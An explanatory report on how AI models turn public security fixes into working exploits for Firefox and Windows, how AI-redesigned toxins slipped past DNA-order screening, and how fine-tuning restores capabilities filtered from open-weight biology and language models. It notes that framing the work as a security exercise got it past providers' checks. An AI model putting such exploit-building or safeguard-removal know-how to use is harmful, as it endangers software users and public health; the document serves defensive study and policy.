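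Windows is a harder target because Microsoft keeps its source code private. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all more recent than the models' training data. The models had to work from the compiled program, the form a computer runs, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and turned eight into full attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The eight attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed a full attack.

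Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14. The ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human and have to choose which flaws are worth weeks of work.

Xiao and colleagues compared these results with Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organizations and is probably faster than most. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. They concluded that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight attacks before any device received the patch.

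The experiment covers only part of a real attack. The JavaScript engine ran outside the full browser, so a criminal would also have had to get past Firefox's other protections. The Windows attacks work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Nobody attacked a real target, which would have required finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The researchers also told the models which change was the security fix, whereas an attacker would have to pick it out from all the routine changes to Firefox's code. Few criminals could have repeated the experiment in June, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and had switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

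### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

By October, attackers could download a model capable of this work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model a complete version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached users yet, then left it to work alone. They didn't point out the security fixes, so the model had to recognize them despite their bland descriptions and choose which ones to use. Its goal was to create a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

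GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. In one case it found a fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but other protections still blocked access to the file. It diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added more stages until the page succeeded.

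Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. The preparation, which included building a realistic offline environment, brought the total spent on Firefox to more than $100,000. A criminal would also have to do some of this preparation, but could reuse it for every later version. None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could give the same description.

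To compromise the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. A shorter patch gap would make attacks based on public fixes harder, but it wouldn't have removed this flaw, because no fix existed yet.

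The table compares the attack times with the time users had to wait for protection.

| Experiment | Attack ready | Fix released | Most users protected | Slowest users protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Firefox | First in under 1 hour, all eight in about 12 hours | Median of 19 days after the fix became public | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mythos Preview on Windows | Within hours | Same day | Day 7, when 90% of managed devices have been offered it | Day 11 or later, after a forced restart |
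| GLM-5.3 on Firefox | 12–48 hours | In a later release, with updates about a week apart | Not measured | Not measured |

The attack times are counted from when the model begins work. The Windows figures overstate how quickly devices are protected, because a device that has been offered a patch may not have installed it. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart to install them, but neither experiment measured how soon people restart it.

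A working exploit doesn't always lead to attacks. In July, exploit code for two critical Firefox flaws became public, but Mozilla knew of no attacks using the code when it released the fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026).

### The failure on Chrome

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none succeeded. The Firefox project cost roughly the same and produced a cheap, repeatable attack, which is decent evidence that Chrome was the harder target for this model with these instructions. Comparing the Chrome spending with the $1,000 price of a Firefox attack would be misleading, because that price leaves out the preparation.

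It is much weaker evidence that Chrome is safe. Ament and colleagues thought better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November and whose early test scores suggested it might be better at this kind of work.

It is also unclear from the comparison why the attacks on Chrome failed. Google may have built stronger barriers between a web page and the user's files, or the model may have missed a usable flaw. The successful attacks on the latest versions of Firefox depended on a single unpublished flaw. If Mozilla had found it a month earlier, some of the Firefox attacks might have failed too.

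Other tests show that GLM models can attack Chrome when researchers give them information about its flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Epoch AI, by contrast, left the model to find flaws itself.

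### Faster releases

The obvious remedy is to release fixes sooner. Since September, Mozilla has released a new version of Firefox every two weeks instead of every four, with smaller updates in between, so users get an update about once a week. Chrome has also moved to weekly updates.

A simple calculation shows how much this can achieve. If releases come every T days and fixes become public at random times, a fix that needs t days of testing will wait on average

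t + T/2 days.

With three days of testing, the average wait is 17 days for monthly releases (T = 28) and 6.5 days for weekly ones. Daily releases would reduce it to 3.5 days, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took half a day. Mozilla would have to give up most of its testing to ship a fix faster than that, and a browser needs several days of trials before release, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*.

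Mozilla can protect people much faster when it doesn't have to change the program. On October 17 it learned that somebody had compromised the private keys behind eight certificates, which could let attackers impersonate websites. In less than three hours, Mozilla had sent a list blocking those certificates to every Firefox user with standard settings, none of whom had to update or restart. People with unusual settings had to wait for a new version. But most security flaws are in the browser's code, and blocking certificates can't fix them.

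Hurried fixes can also fail. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) describes a study by the company Terra Security of fixes that were incomplete or could be bypassed. The share of open-source fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* reports that the share needing another fix within 90 days rose from below 0.5 percent to 2.3 percent.

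Roundcube, a program for reading email in a browser, shows how this happens. In March its developers blocked links to private network addresses but overlooked other ways of writing the same addresses, and closing those gaps took three more fixes between May and August. Terra's figures don't prove that haste is to blame, because more people may be studying patches with AI, and they would find more mistakes even if programmers were no more careless than before.

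### Separating fixes and withholding tests

Mozilla's other idea is to make each fix less useful to an attacker. If fixes for a sandbox escape and for a flaw in the process that displays a web page are public at the same time, an attacker gets clues to both halves of an attack. In October, Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley described a plan to schedule the two kinds of fix so that they overlap less. Thomas dates the announcement to October 29 in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, and Antipov reports that Mozilla hasn't said when the plan will start.

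Suppose a published fix takes a week to reach most users. If Mozilla publishes a fix for each kind of flaw on the same Monday, an attacker has seven days to study both fixes and find the flaws before most users are protected. If it holds back the sandbox fix until the following Monday, most users will have the other fix by then, so an attacker would have to find one of the two flaws without help.

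But the sandbox flaw then stays open for an extra week, which is dangerous if an attacker already knows about it. Mozilla doesn't want the plan to slow its repairs and would have to coordinate several parts of its development process to avoid that. The plan also gives little protection to someone who hasn't updated in a month, because both fixes are public by then and that person has installed neither.

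Epoch AI's result is a more serious problem for the plan, since GLM-5.3 found a missing flaw without help. Mozilla is counting on its own searches with stronger models to make such flaws rare. Since February, it has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to release more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. This leaves fewer flaws for GLM-5.3 to find, but each fix also gives attackers a clue they can use until users install it. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that only more capable models could find before, so access to the best models gives defenders less of an advantage once their fixes are public.

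Mozilla has also gone back to withholding its regression tests until a fix ships. A regression test checks that an old bug hasn't come back, so it can show an attacker how to trigger the bug. Withholding the tests is a minor inconvenience for outside programmers, who can't use them in the meantime, but it may also provide only modest protection. Xiao and colleagues removed the tests from the material they gave the models, and Mythos Preview still produced crashes from 14 of the 18 flaws. They didn't try including the tests, so we don't know how much the tests would have helped, and a weaker model might depend on them more.

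Secrecy can also keep useful information from other defenders. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months, but in May it published a small sample early because it thought other software makers urgently needed to learn from them.

### Memory-safe code

Xiao and colleagues think writing software with fewer flaws is a more durable solution than patching faster or hiding clues, neither of which stops new flaws from appearing. Many serious flaws come from languages such as C and C++, in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them* cites a Google review of 912 serious bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, in which about 70 percent involved memory errors.

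Google has shown that the change can work. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Google did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages while the old code aged. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the total number of flaws fell.

Rewriting old code in a safer language such as Rust takes years, even for a determined software maker, and most have less money than Google. Mozilla helped create Rust but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. Rust also prevents only certain classes of flaw. Developers can more quickly add protections that make a whole type of exploit fail, but the underlying bugs remain, and attackers may find a way round the protections.

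### Would hiding the fixes help?

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Open-source projects would give up some openness, but this can keep attackers from studying a fix in the days or weeks before its release. The Windows results suggest that hiding the source code can't protect users for long after release, since Mythos Preview built eight attacks from compiled updates even though Microsoft keeps its source code permanently private.

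Keeping a fix private until release removes a larger share of the exposure for people who update quickly. Suppose a fix would otherwise be public for 18 days before release, and an attacker needs one day to turn it into an attack. Someone who updates on release day is exposed to this attack for 17 days if the fix was public all along, and not at all if Mozilla kept it private. Someone who updates 60 days after release is exposed for 77 days if the fix was public and 59 if it was private, a reduction of less than a quarter.

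When a software maker hides a fix before release, it loses outside reviewers who might have noticed that the fix was incomplete, and projects that reuse its code get less time to prepare. Even a warning without details can help attackers as well as defenders. In May, the developers of Drupal, a program for running websites, gave advance notice of a critical fix so that users could prepare to install it. Security researchers also used the notice to prepare, and with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they had a working attack 51 minutes after the fix appeared, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. A person had to step in once when the model got stuck. The article estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

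For a browser that updates itself, I expect keeping security fixes secret until release to be worth the trouble, since most of the avoidable exposure comes before users can install them.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Firefox is close to the best case for getting fixes to users quickly, because it updates itself and Mozilla can ship an urgent fix outside the normal schedule. Many organizations take far longer to patch. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited in The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026), organizations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before. They fully patched only 26 percent of such flaws.

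Companies have good reasons for some of the delay. Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug company Bayer, said that companies used to test a patch on a few isolated machines for seven to ten days before installing it more widely. Technology suppliers had told him that attackers now start exploiting a newly patched flaw after six hours and 40 minutes. India's computer emergency team has responded by asking organizations to patch some actively exploited flaws within 12 hours. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that such a deadline can become "a logistical nightmare" in a global organization and encourage rushed fixes.

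*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls the companies slowest to install patches "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software and have too few security staff. Some have neglected security out of inertia, but others have made a fairly rational bet that they aren't worth attacking. The paper argues that AI will make this bet much worse by changing the economics of an attack.

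The argument can be put as a calculation. Let F be the cost of building an exploit, n the number of organizations it can be used against, c the cost of attacking each one, p the chance of success and G the gain from a success. An attack campaign pays if

p × G > F/n + c.

Suppose 20 small clinics use the same outdated program. Each attack costs a criminal $200 to carry out and has a 10 percent chance of earning $10,000, or $1,000 on average. If an expert charges $40,000 for the exploit, the total cost is $2,200 per clinic and the criminal loses money. If an AI model can build the exploit for $2,000, as Mythos Preview did for Windows, the total falls to $300 per clinic and the attacks become profitable, even though the clinics' security hasn't changed.

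The paper also argues that matching today's best defenders won't be enough for these organizations, because attacks will come sooner as well. If an attack is ready after one day, a company that cuts its patching time from 43 days to Autopatch's 11 is still exposed for ten days. SC Media's commentary suggests temporary protection in the meantime, such as switching off the affected feature or limiting who can reach it. Companies should measure how soon they reduce the risk as well as how soon they install the patch.

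Some devices may get patches late or not at all. KIberblick reports that Ament and colleagues are particularly worried about routers and phones, because their updates often take weeks or months. Infosecurity Magazine describes two harder cases, a water utility with a controller certified in 2011 and a hospital with an infusion pump whose maker has changed owners twice. There may be no source code left and no supplier to ask for a fix, so the owner has to shield the device from attackers or replace it.

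## DNA order screening: a flaw found with open protein-design tools

Slow patching matters less when a few companies can install a fix on everyone's behalf, which is roughly the position of the companies that make DNA to order. In October 2023 two Microsoft scientists found that the software these companies use to spot dangerous orders missed thousands of redesigned versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. They had produced the versions with open-source AI tools that anyone could download. They warned the companies privately, helped them update the software, and published the full study two years later.

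### How companies check an order

A biologist who wants a gene can send its sequence, the order of the chemical letters in the DNA, to a company that builds the molecule and ships it. The company's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, employees look into the customer, the customer's institution and the planned use before deciding whether to fill the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains this review from experience as an executive at one of these companies.

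Biosecurity specialists value this checkpoint because a design on a computer can't poison or infect anyone until somebody makes it. The think tank IFP adds that the company learns from an order what someone wants to make and who that person is.

DNA carries the instructions for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The sequence largely determines the shape a chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. But different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Screening software mostly looks for similar sequences, so it can miss a protein whose sequence has changed a great deal while its shape has stayed nearly the same.

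The industry had already dealt with a milder form of this problem. Many DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so when biologists began routinely rewriting genes to work better in other organisms, suppliers had to compare the resulting proteins as well as the DNA. Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), described that change in a Microsoft Research podcast. She thought AI design tools were forcing a similar change because they alter the protein sequence itself.

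### Testing the screening software

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, needed a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann whether open-source tools could disguise a toxin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run variants of ricin through their screening. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100 percent went undetected.

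The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* and extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The researchers generated about 76,000 variants and ran them through four screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports, but missed many of the variants.

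Most changes to a protein stop it working, so missing a broken toxin does no harm. The team therefore used software to predict each variant's shape and picked out those that seemed most likely to work like the original. Before the update, the four programs differed widely in how many of these variants they flagged, and in some cases they flagged barely any. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the updated programs flagged 97 percent of them on average. Science News describes the remaining 3 percent as a share of all the variants, but the 97 percent covers only those judged most likely to work.

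The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous. Some of the missed variants may be harmless even though they were predicted to work, and the 97 percent figure may leave out working toxins that were predicted to fail. A later laboratory study, which checked the predictions using harmless proteins, suggested that current tools may not be good enough to change a protein so that the updated software misses it while the protein still works.

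### From discovery to publication

Horvitz and Wittmann deliberately copied the way security researchers handle software flaws. Their team set up an emergency response group like those that deal with serious computer vulnerabilities. A White House biosecurity official called their finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity.

| Date | What the team did | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
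| October 2023 | Found the flaw and wrote a technical report | Discovery |
| Late 2023 | Warned a few suppliers and officials, who kept it quiet | Private notice to the maker |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Helped fix the software, then tested the fix on more proteins | Writing and testing a patch |
| About July 2024 | Told suppliers worldwide about the flaw and the fix | Security notice with a patch |
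| December 2024 | Posted a version of the study without many of the details | Partial disclosure |
| October 2, 2025 | Published in *Science*, with sensitive data held by IBBIS | Full report without the exploit |

Wittmann said the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two of the discovery, while Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work. Both accounts can be right, because the first patch dealt with ricin, and the team then had to find out whether the same approach worked for other toxins and for viral proteins. Suppliers outside the original group were unprotected for about nine months before they received a warning.

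They then had more than a year to update before the study appeared in *Science*, much longer than the 90 days software makers usually get. Nobody had to threaten them with publication. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the suppliers' association, said the reaction to Microsoft's approach was "gratitude and excitement".

Screening companies have another advantage over Mozilla, whose updates let attackers see what has changed. A supplier can run its screening software on its own machines and update it without releasing it to the public, so attackers learn less about the flaw from the fix. The supplier loses this advantage if it uses open-source screening software.

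The screening patch has to keep up with design tools that are still improving, whereas a software patch usually removes a particular flaw for good. Diggans said the tools in the study were already two years old when it was published, and wanted someone to repeat the test every six months.

### How much to publish

The team wrote the first paper in a month but took one and a half to two years to decide what to include in the published one, because the experts they consulted disagreed about how much was safe to share.

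Some thought even a limited paper would share too much. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that at the October 2023 workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told Horvitz's group that they probably didn't want to distribute it. Other advisers argued that nobody should ever share this kind of information, since an engineered epidemic could kill so many people.

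Others argued that the team was holding back too much, because defenders can't prepare for a threat they aren't allowed to study and other scientists need enough detail to repeat the work. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent malicious readers from reproducing the work. Vagueness also made warnings less convincing. Alexanian said that researchers who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found this study more persuasive than earlier papers on AI and biological risk, many of which contained little data.

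The published version has more detail than the one from December 2024, but IBBIS controls access to three kinds of material:

- the variant sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught;
- the computer code behind the study.

Alexanian said the team judged each item by what it would add for someone who already had the open-source tools, which is the marginal-risk comparison. The record of what the software missed is probably the closest item here to a working exploit. Someone could rebuild the design process from public tools but still wouldn't know which results a supplier had missed. The record should become less useful as suppliers update their software, and IBBIS can release material under the arrangement once the danger has passed.

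An applicant gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and a reason for wanting the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, so they can respond. The team designed the process to rule out suspicious applicants and let most others through, so a researcher without an institution can still apply by explaining the situation. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program going indefinitely.

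This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the Microsoft team could restrict only its own data and code. Other people had already published the design tools, so a stricter journal could have made the flaw less widely known but couldn't have stopped someone from using those tools to find it.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the American security nonprofit NTI, proposes that developers give wide access to low-risk tools and restrict more dangerous ones from the start, while trying to keep access fair for legitimate scientists. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data. Wittmann is more interested in protecting the wider system than in restricting models, because a tool that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one, and nobody can recognize the harmful one from the output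 alone.

### Who installed the update

Microsoft says suppliers adopted the patches globally, but it doesn't name them or say how many did. The July 2024 notice went out through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which Diggans chairs. The consortium has more than 40 member companies and organizations in 10 countries, and suppliers outside it may never have received the update. Some of those suppliers don't screen orders at all, so better screening software makes no difference to them.

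Estimates of how many suppliers screen orders are poor. A forum post, *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, says that around 80 percent of orders go through screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target of more than 80 percent of companies checking both orders and customers. The target is a share of companies, whereas the forum post's figure is a share of orders. If a few large companies handle most orders, 80 percent of orders could go through screening while many small companies do none.

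DNA suppliers that skip screening have lower costs. Gammack says screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a sale, while a competitor that doesn't screen may win the business. Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system".

One careless supplier can undo much of what the others achieve, because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another. In the exposure formula, D(i) becomes the day supplier i installs the update, but the gap stays open for everyone until the slowest supplier has acted:

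exposure = max(0, latest D(i) − A).

If 49 of 50 suppliers update their screening after a month and the last one takes two years, the gap lasts two years for anyone who knows which supplier is last. A buyer who doesn't know risks being checked. If 80 of 100 suppliers screen, for example, someone choosing at random has an 80 percent chance of facing a check on the first order, and a suspicious order can lead to a call to the police.

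That is why Monrad and colleagues want public information to leave some doubt about which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. The drawback of this secrecy about defenders is that customers and journalists can't put pressure on careless companies they can't identify. Rules that tell researchers to buy only from approved suppliers also reveal which suppliers are approved, although an unapproved company may still screen its orders.

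### Short fragments and false alarms

Even suppliers that installed the update can't rely on it indefinitely. In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the updated programs could still recognize redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. They cut 5,505 sequences of dangerous proteins, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments. They also tested fragments of 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

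Two of the four programs worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. One of the others missed too many dangerous fragments, and another raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. To combine the two kinds of mistake in one score, the team used Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

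TP is the number of dangerous sequences that a program classifies correctly, and TN is the number of harmless ones. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program that got 90 percent of each right would score 0.8, and one that got 75 percent of each right would score 0.5.

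The test was somewhat easier than real screening because the team used only variants that at least three of the four programs had already caught at full length. It therefore provides little evidence about the 3 percent that the updated software missed.

False alarms matter because a person has to review them. If a supplier receives 10,000 harmless orders a week and its software wrongly flags 1 percent, employees have to check 100 extra orders, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. An update that caught more redesigned toxins but doubled the false alarms would add another 50 hours a week, and small suppliers might hesitate to install it.

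One way to reduce both kinds of mistake is to screen an order as a whole. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel developed a program that estimates how easily the pieces in an order could fit together into a known toxin. In their test, it flagged every disguised order and no harmless ones, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*.

A more ambitious idea is to predict what a protein does, whether or not it resembles anything known. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are easier to predict than those of a whole virus. Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no program that could do this was ready for suppliers to use. They thought current design tools mostly could not produce working proteins different enough to require one, but they expected similarity matching to become less effective as the tools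 improve.

### What the rules require

The United States has relied mainly on federal research funding to promote DNA screening. A 2024 framework asked federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened orders. The Trump administration ordered a replacement in 2025 but missed its deadline by 15 months. A stricter standard in the 2024 framework was due to take effect on October 13, 2026, but eleven days earlier the promised guidance on how to meet it had still not appeared (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

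The White House published the new policy on November 5. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describe the main changes:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest DNA to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
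| Screening software | Supplier's choice | A program that a federal standards agency has verified |
| Evidence of compliance | Largely suppliers' own statements | Federal tests of software and suppliers |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse unapproved jobs |
| Buyers without federal funding | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

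The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the standards and run the tests. Its new duties depend on funding, which Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts is certain, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Endy still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but warned that someone might try to avoid the 50-nucleotide rule by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers.

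The larger gap is that a company or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirements, but neither has become law, and NTI now hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, with little borne by the AI companies, but major suppliers also support legislation because it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

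The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticizes these frameworks and the American one for focusing on lists of known pathogens, so following them would not necessarily catch a redesigned protein. About 34 percent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda of talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to meet American requirements to sell to American customers. This would give little incentive to suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

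### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from an outside company, so it bypasses central screening unless it has a check of its own. The new American policy requires the machine to get approval from a verified screening program before each job, with limited exceptions for working offline.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening program that already works with benchtop machines and keeps the customer's sequence private. Privacy matters to drug companies, which may not want to send an unpatented design to an outsider. Because the program is free, manufacturers have one less reason to leave screening out.

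But the policy applies only to new machines, and many older ones are still in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require them to. An old synthesizer may stay in a laboratory without screening until its owner chooses to replace it, whereas a browser maker can update an old computer overnight. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter the DNA of existing organisms without ordering a whole sequence. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

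## Open-weight biology models and the time biological defense takes

DNA screening can stop an attacker only when somebody orders DNA. The developer of a biology model can act earlier by excluding data about dangerous viruses from the model's training. If this worked, the developer could publish the weights for all biologists to use, and an attacker who removed the safeguards would still have a model without dangerous capabilities.

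### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a prominent genome language model. It learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion pairs of DNA letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and released the weights. Biologists can use it to estimate the effect of a genetic change or to write new DNA.

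Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in its training data but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. One developer told Stanford University (2025) that the aim was to stop people from using Evo 2 to create new or more dangerous diseases. When prompted for the missing viruses, the model produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

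But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and many virus genomes are public. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training would bring back what the developers had left out. One test was to pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although that virus was not in the model's training data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, and the retrained version scored 0.59. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

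The training restored some of the ability, but the retrained model was still worse at this task than an existing tool, so it added little risk. Black and colleagues did not test whether it could write the genome of a working virus, an ability that would be more worrying. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which also used Evo 2, reports that excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases. Some information relevant to misuse may have been in the model before any extra training.

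Black and colleagues couldn't compare Evo 2 with a version whose original training included these viruses, so they couldn't tell how much excluding them had weakened the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

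Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on the rest. Most of the loss on this task came from one family of viruses, though, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

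Further training then restored nearly all the lost performance, and for the largest model the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so a much larger model might be harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, and no test yet connects the two for this kind of model. They concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling data has some promise, because the models learned little about a family of viruses missing from their training data from the families they had seen.

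### Removing dangerous text

Chatbots learn their biology from text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. A less strict version used a small AI model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

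The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material, usually fail within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of such training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

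The attacks stopped at 10,000 steps, so it is unknown how many steps would break the protection completely. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the result to mean that 10,000 steps are enough to undo the filter, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported only that the models resisted up to that point, but they didn't consider it a high barrier. Someone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more for very little money.

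Computing is only part of the expense:

cost of restoring = computing + suitable data + expertise

For text models, data may be the largest expense. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Protein sequences are mostly public, so someone restoring capabilities to a protein model can avoid most of this expense. Expertise is also becoming easier to get. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biology models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

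The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, because filtered models could then answer well, as unfiltered ones could. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, which limits how much the model adds. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped when the missing information was supplied. No combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied information together.

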